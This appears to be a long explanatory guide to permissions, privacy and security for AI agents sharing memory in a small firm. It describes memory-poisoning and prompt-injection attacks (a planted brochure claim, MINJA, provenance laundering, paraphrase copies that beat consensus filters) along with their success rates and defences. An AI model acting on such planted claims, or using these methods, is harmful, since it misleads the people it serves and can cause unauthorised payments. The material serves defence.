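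xAI's guidance for Okta and Microsoft Entra ID shows how borrowing works in practice. Both are identity providers, which let staff sign in to many work applications with one account. The guidance first appeared on 2 September, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). xAI's *Configure identity and access* tells administrators not to create a separate Grok Bot application. Employees get access through the firm's existing Cursor application, then sign in to other work applications as themselves in the Bot's browser.

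This can conflict with the firm's security rules. Many companies accept sign-ins only from computers they manage, but the Bot's computer is an unmanaged Linux machine in Cursor's cloud. xAI's basic fix is to exempt employees who use Grok Bot, so they can sign in from Linux with a password and one other factor, such as a prompt on their phone. It advises against turning the rule off for everyone.

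xAI assures administrators that this won't weaken sign-in on employees' laptops, and for the laptops that is right. But the exception recognises a person and a type of machine, not a particular Bot. Someone who stole an employee's password and tricked her into approving the phone prompt could presumably use the same exception from a Linux machine of their own. An administrator can reduce this risk by limiting the exception to the applications that the Bot needs. In Entra ID she can also require a passkey that works without a managed device.

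Revoking the employee's access in the identity provider ends her sessions on the Bot's computer. This is convenient when she leaves the company, but much less convenient when she still works there and only her agent should lose access.

An agent with its own identity avoids this problem. Anthropic's training lesson *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?* contrasts an agent that has its user's credentials with one that several people use and that "operates as itself". The team decides what the shared agent can access, but the lesson doesn't explain how to set those permissions.

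Salesforce's Agent Identity, announced on 3 December 2026, lets a user give an agent less access to Salesforce than she has. In Dotson (2026), *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, Desiree Motamedi, the company's chief marketing officer, describes an agent that can read account details and draft an email but can't send it until she has reviewed it. An earlier Salesforce feature, Trusted Agent Identity, had agents act with a specific user's permissions and request approval by phone before high-stakes actions.

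The newer approach is better for an agent with a narrow job, because the ban on sending no longer depends on the agent following an instruction. However, users can still give an agent all their own permissions, and the settings control access to Salesforce, not to a firm's bookkeeping service or job board. Motamedi's example is mainly about narrower permissions, so a buyer who wants a separate identity for clear records should check whether an agent's changes appear under its own name or the employee's.

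Giving an agent its own identity creates a new risk when several people use it, because anyone who can give it tasks may be able to use its access. Grok Bot's Team Bots have a setting, off by default, that lets a Bot's manager share a personal login with it. Everyone who uses the Bot then acts through the manager's account, even when the Bot makes changes. OpenAI lets administrators control who may publish a workspace agent with shared connections. A cautious operator would give a shared agent only the access that all its users could safely have.

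### Choosing a method for each of the firm's accounts

The manager can use connected apps for the client mailbox and the booking calendar, since she can revoke their tokens without changing a password. She will still need a way to control what the inbox agent sends. In the bookkeeping service, she can create a limited user that enters bills but can't approve payments. If the applicant database allows it, the colleague who runs the recruiting agent can create a similar user there that schedules interviews but can't export or delete records. Limited users reduce the harm a misled agent can do when it reaches an account it was never meant to use, although they don't reduce the number of agent-account pairs.

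If the job board offers only one login for the whole firm, the colleague can sign in when the recruiting agent has a vacancy to post, sign out afterwards and keep the password out of Vault.

The card account is the only one that no agent should be able to open. The expenses agent needs to know what the firm spent, but someone can download the monthly statement for it. The agent can still prepare payments in the bookkeeping service for the manager to make. This takes her a few minutes a month and prevents agents from spending money through the card account.

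Before the agents start work, she should sign out of one account, revoke its token if it has one, and ask each agent in turn to open it. If an agent gets in, she has probably missed a saved login.

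## Setting who can read and write the shared memory

Signing an agent out of an account stops it from reading new data there, but the agent keeps whatever it has already saved. If a recruiting agent loses access to the applicant database on Friday, its memory can still hold a salary figure it copied on Thursday. Another agent that can read that entry gets the figure without opening the database. So the operator has to set memory permissions separately from account permissions.

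### Why access to the source isn't enough

A database checks permissions when somebody opens a record, but it has no control over where an agent's summary of that record goes.

Checking permissions when an agent fetches data doesn't stop people who lack access from seeing that data in its replies. This can happen in PromptQL, a product in which several colleagues can work with the same agent. According to PromptQL's *Bots*, a bot uses the permissions of whoever is asking and switches when someone else asks. Software outside the model enforces this, so a user can't get the bot to fetch data with a teammate's access. But everyone who can see the bot can read its replies, including people who couldn't open the source. If a finance lead asks a shared bot for the month's payroll, colleagues without access to payroll data can read the answer, even though the permission check worked correctly.

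PromptQL recommends using a private bot for sensitive work and sending only selected results to the shared one. That works if the finance lead thinks to use the private bot before she asks her question. Once she has asked the shared bot, she can delete the message, but not the copies that people or bots have already made elsewhere.

The problem lasts longer with memory, because a saved entry may turn up weeks later in the context of an agent that didn't exist when she asked the question. In a chat, she can at least check who is present.

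One remedy is to keep restrictions attached to the text. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a design for a security layer beneath the agents. It would label each memory item with its origin and the policy that applies to it, and carry those labels forward. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested one thing such a scheme needs, a reliable record of where each entry came from and how it changed (its provenance). The researchers saved 50 chains of four entries in a commercial memory service called MemClaw, with each later entry naming the one before it. They traced all 50 chains back to the start and identified the correct writer at every step. However, their test program supplied the links, so the result shows that the service preserves links but not that an agent would record them when it rewrites something in its own words.

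Even with perfect labels, the operator would still have to decide who should see what. An applicant's record contains both her interview time and her salary demand, and the inbox agent may need the interview time but should not see the salary demand. If every entry inherited the permissions of its source, the operator would have to share both or neither.

### Contextual integrity and the customer who plans to expand

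Contextual integrity, set out by the information ethics scholar Helen Nissenbaum in 2004, is the view that information should flow only as the setting in which it was given allows. She describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer would break those terms, even though the doctor had every right to read the file.

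Salesforce announced Agent Memory in December 2026, alongside Agent Identity. Dotson reports that Agent Memory captures information the company's existing data platform wouldn't otherwise contain, drawn from conversations among agents, employees and customers. In his example, a customer tells a sales agent that her company plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent later uses this to plan campaigns.

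This seems proper in the ordinary case, because the customer was talking to a supplier about her business and presumably expected the supplier to act on what she said. An invitation to a seminar on European tax rules would hardly surprise her. It would be different if she had mentioned the plan under a confidentiality agreement, before telling her own staff. It would also be different if the marketing agent named her company in a public campaign about firms moving to Europe, or if it also wrote proposals for her main competitor.

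The marketing agent might have permission to read her customer record in all of these cases. Salesforce describes a wider platform, the Enterprise AI Harness, in which agents and models can share context while security controls limit each agent to what it is authorised to access. Those controls can determine whether the marketing agent may open her file, but they can't take account of her request for discretion unless somebody has stored it. "Expanding into Europe" is therefore a poor memory entry. A better one would be "Plans to open in Europe next year; told to sales in confidence on 3 March; not public", which lets the software and the next agent take her request into account.

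When memory draws on many sources, it is easy to lose track of the setting in which someone disclosed a piece of information. *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, by Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan, describes earlier work at Salesforce, from which the December product may differ. The system could derive memories from customers' chats with human support staff, conversations with bots, spreadsheets and PDFs. It attached long-term memories to an individual's profile, which makes it easy to combine everything known about a person, whatever she was doing when she disclosed it. The researchers recognise part of the danger. They keep the context of a current conversation separate from long-term memory, because mixing them can preserve private or one-off information by mistake.

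Contextual integrity doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements about what a setting allows. Sales staff and customers may disagree in good faith, and no small firm can debate every fact. Leaving the judgement to the model also seems unwise. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* cites ConfAIde, a benchmark on which capable models disclosed information that people would have withheld. It is more practical for the operator to sort information into a few kinds in advance, decide where each may go, and have software enforce these rules as far as it can.

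### Private or shared by default

The default matters most for entries that nobody thinks about. In Oracle's *Long-Term Memory Support for Agents*, notes on past interactions belong by default to one user and one agent, while the user's preferences about format, tone and level of detail are available to all agents. Grok Bot and Tencent's Team Memory also lean towards privacy, whereas Claude Tag shares its notes from public channels.

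If entries are shared by default, somebody has to notice and restrict each sensitive one, whereas if they are private by default, somebody has to notice and share each useful one. People will make mistakes under both, but failing to share an entry usually does less harm than failing to restrict one. A manager who is annoyed at having to repeat an instruction can still share the entry. If an agent has already used a confidential entry in an email, changing the setting won't recall the email.

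She may not have time to correct a wrong setting either. In tests of MemClaw, eight newly saved entries all appeared in the first search that followed, after a median of 0.83 seconds.

When memory is private by default, colleagues have to repeat the same correction, as Asana complains. Setting a default for each kind of information, as Oracle's split suggests, could reduce this repetition. Preferences about how a report should look can be shared from the start, while remarks about the people in the report should stay private until someone decides to share them.

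### Who may read and who may write

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes four scopes for a memory entry: visible to one agent, to a defined group of agents, to the whole customer organisation, or only under a specific restriction. Its main rule is that an agent may retrieve an entry only if the operator's policy entitles that agent to see entries with that scope. The software must check this on every route by which the agent could get the entry.

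Retrieval in this design takes five steps:

1. The software finds entries close in meaning to the agent's question.
2. It removes those that the agent isn't entitled to see.
3. It deals with outdated and contradictory versions.
4. It adds the record of where each entry came from.
5. It ranks what remains and delivers it.

Without the filter in the second step, the search would choose entries only by how closely they match the question. A question about an applicant's pay most closely matches the confidential entry about her pay, so a good search engine would readily return that entry, even to those not allowed to read it.

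Permission to write needs to be set separately from permission to read. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers who build agents, lets several agents use the same memory store with different permissions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a store for the whole organisation that agents can only read, alongside a store for each user that they can also change. The read-only setting protects shared facts from agents' mistakes and from outsiders' attempts to plant hostile entries.

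Restricting write access also protects confidentiality. An agent that can read one user's private store and write to the organisation's store can copy a private fact to where everybody's agents will find it, without breaking either store's rules. For each agent, the operator should list what it can read and where it can write, then check who can read those places. The memories in Anthropic's service are files that the agent handles with ordinary command-line tools, so the list should include any shared folder on the same system.

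Somebody still has to update the read-only store. On PromptQL's Team plan, bots propose changes to a shared wiki, and a person reviews them before they take effect. This is slow, but it means a person checks one agent's notes before they enter everyone else's context. Bhonsle and colleagues describe automatic "write gates" that test for quality, for instance by catching duplicates. These don't replace the reviewer, because an accurate and well-sourced salary figure could easily pass a quality check even if it shouldn't be shared.

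Permissions also change as people join and leave projects. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, addresses this with access rules that can change over time and an uneditable record of where each entry came from. In principle, a system could use such a record to withhold entries that came from a source the user may no longer open. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* credits Collaborative Memory with both features but finds that the design doesn't make replacing outdated facts a basic operation and comes with no measurements of whether its access rules hold in a live service.

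### Which entry counts when two conflict

Suppose a candidate asks for 58,000 in March and 62,000 in April, and both figures are in memory. A system can use the newer entry, use the one from the more trusted source, or keep both and mark the conflict.

Preferring the newer entry can give an outdated figure, because an entry's date shows only when an agent saved it. An agent that summarises the March email in May will create a newer entry with the older figure.

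Bhonsle and colleagues rank trusted company records above remarks in conversation. They also store a confidence level, so an agent can treat a fact as uncertain. The ranking seems right for a bank account number or an agreed fee, but it can fail when the remark is a correction, as when a customer mentions in a chat that her company has moved and the official record still has the old address. An agent should then report the conflict to someone who can update the record, rather than just keep using the higher-ranked source.

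Tests of MemClaw show that an earlier step in the system can stop a sensible conflict rule from running. The researchers saved 200 pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different values for the region where a service was running. In the 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both statements, it marked the older one as outdated every time, within about six seconds. But it accepted only 194 of the 400 statements. An earlier check for duplicates rejected the rest, partly because contradictory statements can have almost identical wording. Overall, MemClaw detected a contradiction in 49% of the pairs.

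The test program's repetitive wording caused some of the rejections, so the 49% isn't a good estimate of what would happen in an office. The mechanism is still worrying because "she wants 58,000" and "she wants 62,000" differ by only one number, and a store could discard the update as a repeat and keep supplying the old figure. MemClaw's structural check for contradictions also covered only properties it treated as having a single value, and skipped the others without warning. An operator can test for both problems by saving a fact, changing one detail, and asking an agent for the current version in a new chat.

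Anthropic promises that agents working on the same store at the same time won't overwrite each other's changes, but two agents can still save contradictory statements.

### When entries expire

A rule for resolving conflicts between entries works only if new information arrives. A candidate who withdraws won't write again to revise her salary demand, so nothing will contradict the old entry and the agents will treat it as current indefinitely. The operator has to give such entries an end date or name an event that ends them.

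The right end point depends on the information. An interview time is useless the day after the interview. A salary demand is no longer needed once the firm fills the post, although data protection duties may affect how long the firm keeps it. A time zone can stay indefinitely with an occasional check. The customer's European plan needs two end dates, because the plan may go out of date in a year, while the need for secrecy ends when her company announces it.

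Products differ in how much they help operators expire old memories. Bhonsle and colleagues give each memory fields for its type, time, source and confidence, and controls over how long it lasts. They also condense older events into summaries, and an operator should check that these don't keep details that were supposed to expire. The launch post for memory in Claude Managed Agents describes restoring earlier versions and redacting content from the history, but no automatic expiry. Since developers can manage the memory files through Anthropic's API, they could schedule a program to delete old ones.

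### How often the rules fail

Operators rarely see whether a memory service enforces its own scopes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is unusual in testing this on a live service, and three of its five authors work for Caura.ai, the company behind the service. The researchers set up four groups of six agents under one customer account. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone, each with a unique marker. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 192 searches, 28 should have found the secret and 164 should not.

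The search returned a forbidden secret in 72 of the 164 cases, or 44%. It also missed 4 of the 28 secrets it should have found. These searches used a key with authority over the whole customer account, so the results alone don't show what an agent with its own restricted key could reach.

The researchers therefore gave agents their own keys and tried a second route, fetching an entry directly by its identifier. An agent with no right to read outside its group fetched another group's entry. The software had identified the agent correctly but checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer. The company fixed the fault the next day. In a repeat test, the service refused all 36 attempts by agents without the right and allowed all 36 by agents that had it.

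In a separate test of ordinary sharing, agents from other groups searched for 40 facts and found none in 80 attempts, though the 95% confidence interval includes leak rates of up to 4.6%. Two tests of search in the same service gave results of 44% and zero, so an operator shouldn't rely on a single reassuring figure from a vendor. The study covers only one service. The researchers published results that reflect badly on their own product, which makes the figures easier to believe.

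Information can also leak without anyone retrieving the entry that contains it. Suppose the recruiting agent writes to the inbox agent, "Please postpone the offer meeting until the manager has approved pay above the usual range." The message contains no figure, but any reader who knows the range can tell that the candidate has asked for more.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) analyses leaks of this kind in a chain of agents, where each agent has its own secret and passes only its output to the next. The paper measures leakage as mutual information, $I(O;S)$, which is how much an output $O$ reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret $S$. It is zero when the output reveals nothing about the secret.

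Suppose agent $i$'s output leaks at most $\epsilon_i$ about its own secret, and the secrets are independent of one another. For a chain of $N$ agents, they derive this limit on what the final output can leak about all the secrets together:

$$I(O_N; S_1, \ldots, S_N) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\epsilon_i$$

If four agents each have the same limit $\epsilon$, the bound is $8\epsilon + 4\epsilon + 2\epsilon + \epsilon$, or 15 times what each may leak about its own secret. The first agent's leak counts most because three others process it afterwards.

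This is an upper bound, and it is probably too high. If the agent's other inputs are unrelated to the secrets and to one another, rewording a message can't add information about an earlier secret, so the total can't exceed the plain sum, which is 4ε for four agents. Asif and Amiri report that leakage grew with the length of the chain in their experiments. Even this smaller bound supports their practical conclusion that a chain can leak more than the limit set for each agent, so an operator who has approved each agent separately still has to check the chain's final output.

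### Keeping a salary demand from the inbox agent

A senior designer applies to the twelve-person studio and says on the phone that she wants 62,000 a year. The colleague who handles hiring pastes his notes into a chat with the recruiting agent, and the software saves the figure to its memory without asking him. The candidate works for one of the studio's clients. The inbox agent uses the same memory when it drafts replies to that client, so a careless draft could reveal to her employer that she is looking for another job and what salary she wants.

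She gave the figure so that the studio could decide whether to make her an offer. That covers the colleague, the studio manager and the recruiting agent, but not an agent that writes to clients. The firm can turn this into a rule:

| Choice | Rule for a candidate's pay demand |
|---|---|
| Default | Private to recruiting |
| Who may read it | The recruiting agent, the hiring colleague and the studio manager |
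| Who may write it | The colleague, in the applicant database; the agent's memory holds only "see applicant record" |
| What the inbox agent may receive | Free interview times, without names |
| If two figures conflict | The applicant database counts, and the agent reports the difference to the colleague |
| Expiry | The colleague removes it when the post is filled or the candidate withdraws |

In a product with separate memory stores, the operator can enforce the reading rule by giving only the recruiting agent access to the recruiting store. In Grok Bot, the computer is shared, so the colleague has to run the recruiting agent under his own account. The agent may not follow the instruction to save only a pointer to the record, so after the first few calls he should check what it has saved.

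Separate accounts don't help if the candidate sends her demand to the client mailbox by mistake, because the inbox agent will read it first and may save it to its own memory. That agent needs a matching instruction to pass applicants' messages to the manager without saving their contents, and the manager should delete anything it has saved.

The firm can test the rule with a harmless marked entry, as the researchers did with MemClaw:

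1. The colleague invents an applicant with an unusual name and an unusual pay demand, such as 61,473. He gives both to the recruiting agent in the way that real details arrive.
2. In a new chat, he asks the recruiting agent what the applicant wants. If it can't find the figure, a failure by the inbox agent to find it would prove nothing.
3. The manager asks the inbox agent the same question, without mentioning the figure herself. She then asks what applicants in general are hoping to earn, and has it draft an email about the applicant's interview.
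4. She searches for 61,473 in the inbox agent's saved memories, files, drafts, calendar entries and messages to other agents, and in the coordinator's summaries if she has kept it.
5. They repeat the test with a new figure after a week of normal work, and again whenever they change an account or the vendor changes how memory works.
6. They delete the invented applicant, so that no agent tries to interview her.

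If the figure appears in the third or fourth step, where it appears should help the manager find the route it took. A clean result is weaker evidence, because twenty independent attempts without a leak are still compatible with a true leak rate of about 14%. The marker can also only reveal copies of the figure, so the test would miss a message about pay above the usual range. To catch hints like that, the manager and her colleague have to read some of the recruiting agent's outgoing messages, starting with those about applicants who work for the studio's clients.

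## Keeping planted instructions out of shared memory

The designer who wanted 62,000 meant the studio no harm, and what she said was true. But the inbox agent also reads mail from anyone who has the studio's address, and some senders may try to mislead it. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that a model treats as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. If an agent saves that text, or a summary of it, the attack becomes memory poisoning, in which false information or hidden instructions in an agent's memory affect later tasks.

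### From one agent's inbox to another agent's payment

Suppose the design firm's four agents saved everything to one memory. A brochure from a printing company arrives in the client mailbox. Along with prices and opening hours, it includes a false statement that the studio has approved the company as a supplier. The inbox agent saves a summary. Three weeks later, the manager asks the expenses agent to prepare a deposit for one of the studio's approved printers. The agent searches the memory, finds the company and prepares the payment. Both agents have done their ordinary work, and the manager has never seen the brochure.

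Without memory, a planted instruction can affect an agent only while the document containing it is in that agent's context. Once the instruction is saved to memory, it can affect the agent later too, and if the memory is shared, it can reach agents that never opened the document. To influence the expenses agent, which prepares payments, the sender only had to mislead the inbox agent, whose job doesn't include paying anyone.

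The delay also makes the harm harder to trace, because by then nobody is looking at the brochure. It doesn't seem to weaken the attack much either. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) placed up to eight other sessions between the planting and the trigger, and undefended agents still carried out the attacker's action in 51–61% of cases.

An invented rate shows how exposure grows. If one stored document in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that a memory of $n$ documents contains at least one hostile document is

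$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

An agent that stores 250 documents a week has a 22% chance of storing at least one hostile document that week. If four such agents share a memory, they store 1,000 documents a week between them, and the chance that the memory receives at least one hostile document rises to 63%. Over four weeks, that chance rises to 98%.

Sharing a memory lets each agent retrieve everything the other three have stored, although the four agents together take in no more hostile documents than they would with separate memories. After a week, the expenses agent has a 22% chance of having a hostile document in its memory if the memories are separate, and a 63% chance if they are shared.

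This calculation assumes that whether one document is hostile doesn't depend on whether others are. That assumption fails if an attacker sends forty messages in one afternoon. If hostile documents arrive in batches at the same average rate, more weeks will have none, but a bad week will have several.

### How often the attacks succeed

A hostile document does no harm until an agent retrieves it and acts on it, and researchers disagree widely about how often that happens.

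MINJA, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, needs no direct access to the memory. The attacker asks the agent questions as any other user would, and the agent writes the poisoned records itself. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites about 98% injection success for MINJA where several users share an agent, and elsewhere gives its success as 76–99%. Injection success measures how often poisoned records get into the memory, not how often they then mislead another user.

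Later tests of that question found lower rates. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the released MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about patient records using a memory its users share. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent wrote code for the wrong patient in response to 66.7% of the victims' questions. The percentages suggest the test had only about 30 questions, so the true rate could be well above or below 66.7%. Sharma's own query-only attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials.

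Whether a planted instruction works depends heavily on the model and the type of memory. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a single tool result plants an instruction that stays dormant until a later session. With a memory that retrieves old text by its similarity to the question, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases on Kimi-K2.5, 20% on GPT-5.4, 10% on GLM-5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a memory that stores extracted facts instead, the success rate fell to zero on Kimi-K2.5 but rose to 15% on GLM-5. An operator therefore can't assume that a product is safe because its model did well with a different type of memory.

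Results varied as widely in other tests. Louck reproduced four published attacks on eight models and found average success rates between 7% and 78%. Direct attacks in his own benchmark succeeded in 84% of cases. Li and colleagues also used MPBench, which pairs users' requests with web pages, emails and documents. Without defenses, agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 endorsed or acted on the planted claim in 10.9% of cases, compared with 26.7% for GPT-5.6-terra and 49.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

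At the GPT-5.6-terra rate, the firm's weekly risk would fall from 63% to about 23%, assuming that a matching request follows every planted entry. The risk would be lower if many planted entries never matched a request. Legitimate memories may also dilute the attack, a finding Sharma attributes to Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues. If so, an agent in its first week may be easier to poison than one with months of notes.

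### How a summary hides its source

The expenses agent might have been more careful if the memory had said "A brochure claims that the studio has approved this printer". A summary can easily shorten that to "Approved supplier", which looks like the studio's own decision. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this provenance laundering. Summarising removes the sign that a claim came from an untrusted source but keeps the part that can trigger an action.

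When agents summarise text to save space, the source is an obvious thing to leave out, so a planted instruction can be separated from its source without anyone intending it. The summary may contain no suspicious wording or instructions, only a false statement about what the user wants or has agreed to.

Xu and colleagues measured laundering separately from successful attacks. In one test, memories written by a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, led to the attacker's action in only 8.3% of cases, but 99.0% of the memories presented the outside claim as the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. Memory can therefore be full of false claims even when few attacks succeed, and a different model may act on those claims after an upgrade.

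Louck describes two other ways a claim from an untrusted source can come to look trustworthy. A trusted tool may repeat it, as when a bookkeeping service returns the description that a supplier typed on an invoice. Several planted documents may also make the same claim, which looks like independent confirmation.

### Filters that judge the text

A content filter judges from a memory's text whether it looks dangerous. It may search for certain words, use a trained classifier or ask another language model. Filters can catch crude attacks, but laundered claims contain little for them to detect.

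Louck tested this by having a model rate each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, then varying the threshold at which the software blocked it. The only threshold that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. A looser one allowed 85.2% of legitimate actions but let 18.5% of attacks succeed. Allowing all legitimate actions raised the attack success rate to at least 25.9%. No threshold could separate attacks from legitimate actions, because the laundered claims and the honest ones both looked harmless.

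Another kind of filter checks whether the retrieved memories agree. A-MemGuard works this way, and in tests by Li and colleagues it cut attack success from 26.7% to 13.1% on GPT-5.6-terra, but only from 49.8% to 41.0% on GPT-4o-mini. When the attacker supplied five paraphrased copies of each claim, success on GPT-4o-mini reached 68.1%, because the copies formed the consensus the filter checked against. Shared memory could create this problem without extra effort by the attacker, because if three agents each summarise the same brochure, their entries may look like three sources in agreement.

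### Labels that survive a summary

A more promising approach is to record where text came from and keep that record when an agent rewrites the text. This applies information-flow control, a method from 1970s computer security that tracks what happens when a system combines data with different levels of trust. Its integrity rule is that a result can be no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input.

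Xu and colleagues write the rule for memory as

$$\text{auth}(q) \preceq \min_i \text{auth}(o_i)$$

where $q$ is a claim in a memory entry, the $o_i$ are the sources that support it, and $\text{auth}$ is the authority each one has. If the inbox agent combines the manager's note with the printer's brochure, a claim that rests on the brochure has only the brochure's authority. The software keeps the label outside the text, based on how the text arrived, so the agent can't change it by rewording the entry.

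Determining which sources a summary depends on is harder. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a system that links each new entry to the entries that were in the agent's context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. If the weight is above a threshold, the new entry inherits the older one's label. An entry with no link above the threshold counts as trusted.

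The simplest version of MemLineage gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, so the untrusted label always passes to new entries, even those the untrusted source did not influence. A more selective version asks a second model to estimate how much each retrieved entry influenced the new one. These estimates may fall as agents summarise earlier summaries. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, the next four are 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rounds of summarising and disappears in the fifth, and a claim from a stranger's email then counts as trusted. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would keep the label through all five rounds, but would also label more harmless entries as untrusted.

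### Checks at the moment of action

Labels only help if software acts on them. Xu and colleagues built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which checks the labels whenever an agent tries to use a tool. It uses six levels of authority, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Reading requires at least external authority, moving around a website requires user-history authority, and actions with outside effects, such as purchases and changes to credentials, require user-confirmed authority.

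With the printer's brochure, the check would work like this:

1. The expenses agent proposes a payment to the printing company.
2. The firewall looks for the memories that supplied the company's name and account.
3. It finds that they came from an email and have only external authority.
4. A payment requires the user's confirmation, so the firewall refuses it or asks the manager to confirm that payee.

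A confirmation for a different supplier wouldn't help, because the firewall matches each confirmation to a specific target. The check uses fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment of whether the payment seems reasonable.

The researchers removed one part at a time and found that both the labels and the check are necessary. When memories contained a readable note of their source but nothing checked it, attacks succeeded in at least 96.7% of the invented scenarios. A check without reliable labels stopped all the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action in those scenarios.

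SAFE-Mem, the system by Li and colleagues, checks earlier as well, when it chooses which memories to put in the agent's context. It gives each claim three labels. The kind describes what the claim would do if the agent accepted it: describe something, state a fact about someone, express a preference, set a rule or grant a permission. The authority is the strongest kind that the source is entitled to establish. The scope is the person to whom that authority applies. A claim can serve only at the lower of its kind and its authority:

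$$\lambda(c)=\min(\kappa(c),\alpha(c))$$

Here $\kappa$ is the kind of claim that $c$ is, and $\alpha$ is its authority. The claim that the studio has approved the printer is a permission, but it came from a brochure, which has only the authority to describe. If the manager asks what the brochure said, SAFE-Mem can retrieve the claim. If she asks which suppliers the studio has approved, it leaves the claim out. The agent keeps the information without treating it as her decision, which seems better than deleting everything a stranger wrote.

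### How well the three defences work

The table gives the main results that each team reported for its own system.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on useful memory | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | None in three scripted attacks or in small tests with live models | All four simple tasks still worked; 9 of 13 legitimate actions survived when trusted and untrusted information were mixed | Larger tests with live models; attackers who probe for the threshold |
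| Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall | None with correct labels | All confirmed actions worked in the main tests; 79% when the confirmation was harder to find | Shared memory; authority passed between agents; small actions that add up to serious harm |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2%, against 10.9–49.8% without a defence | Recall of what users asked the agent to keep rose from 72–80% to 83–86% | False facts that claim no special authority; text that an attacker persuades a user to endorse |

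MemLineage's reports of zero successful attacks need the most caution. The main results came from a program with fixed inputs, so they show that the mechanism works as designed, not how often an attack would succeed in use. In a test with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex, the harmful action occurred in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%. Ouyang and Hou also report cases where MemLineage lets an attack through, for example when the agent doesn't record the source or the estimated influence is too low. A stricter setting closes these gaps, but it also refuses sensitive actions based on a reminder the user gave directly, because that reminder has no earlier entry to support it.

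When Li and colleagues retested MemLineage on MPBench, attacks on GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 24.6% of the time, barely less than the 26.7% without a defense. This contradicts the original results less than it seems to, because MemLineage checks sensitive actions, while MPBench also counts answers that endorse the planted claim. An operator should care about both, because if an agent tells the manager that the printer is an approved supplier, she may make the payment herself, which a check on the agent's actions won't prevent.

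The firewall depends on accurate records. When 20% of the source labels were missing, it still stopped the attacks but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of the risk labels were wrongly downgraded, 11.2% did. In another test, with 20 distracting memories added, the firewall blocked about a fifth of legitimate actions when the agent retrieved only 10 memories, because the agent often missed the one that held the user's confirmation. Retrieving 20 memories raised the share of legitimate actions allowed to 99.0%.

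SAFE-Mem is the only one of the three that tests memory shared among users. Under the MINJA attack, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but the final check stopped all of that code from running. Without the scope label, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem. Separate memories would probably do less harm at the design firm, whose agents have little use for each other's notes.

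With GPT-5.6-terra, SAFE-Mem still stored the planted claim in 38.0% of attack cases, but the claim reached the agent's context for the matching request in only 1.1%. The researchers also rewrote the attacks to target individual parts of the design, for example by signing a document in the account owner's name. Attack success rose by no more than 1.4 percentage points on any of the three models tested.

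SAFE-Mem was less effective against ordinary mistakes. When a document only suggested something about the user, its agents still stated it as fact in about half the cases, compared with 54–65% without a defence. The scoring is approximate because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and agreed with the researchers' labels on 83.5% of them.

Results for Louck's system, TMA-NM, depend heavily on how it is tested. The system ties a claim's authority to its origin and lets an outside claim support an important action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the claim or the user authorises the action. In Louck's tests, no attack succeeded and every properly confirmed action went ahead. Li and colleagues interpreted the design as withholding everything that came from outside. They also found few successful attacks (0.5–2.7%), but their agents recalled only 2.0–9.6% of what users had asked them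 to remember. When they applied the design only to security-relevant values, attack success on GPT-4o-mini rose to 39.4%. Researchers have an interest in their own system doing well, so a buyer should look for a test by someone else and check which kind of useful memory it measured.

### What the formal guarantees prove

Several of these papers include mathematical proofs, which a vendor may one day cite to advertise a "provably secure" memory. Each proof covers only a specific claim under stated conditions.

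Sharma proves that a filter with fixed rules can't guarantee safety in the worst case if it looks only at the content. The proof assumes that an attacker with unlimited resources can always find fluent text that is close enough to the question and passes the filter. The theorem doesn't hold for a filter that rejects every memory, since it would also reject every attack. The conclusion is plausible for filters that let useful memories through, but a worst-case result doesn't show how often a particular filter fails.

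His own defence for users who can write to the memory offers a numerical guarantee. The system retrieves 20 memories, gives the model a random five of them, and asks for an answer. It does this five times and accepts the majority verdict. If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, it appears in a quarter of the samples on average. Even if the model gives the attacker's answer every time it sees the poison, the chance that this happens in at least three of the five runs is

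$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i}=10.4\%$$

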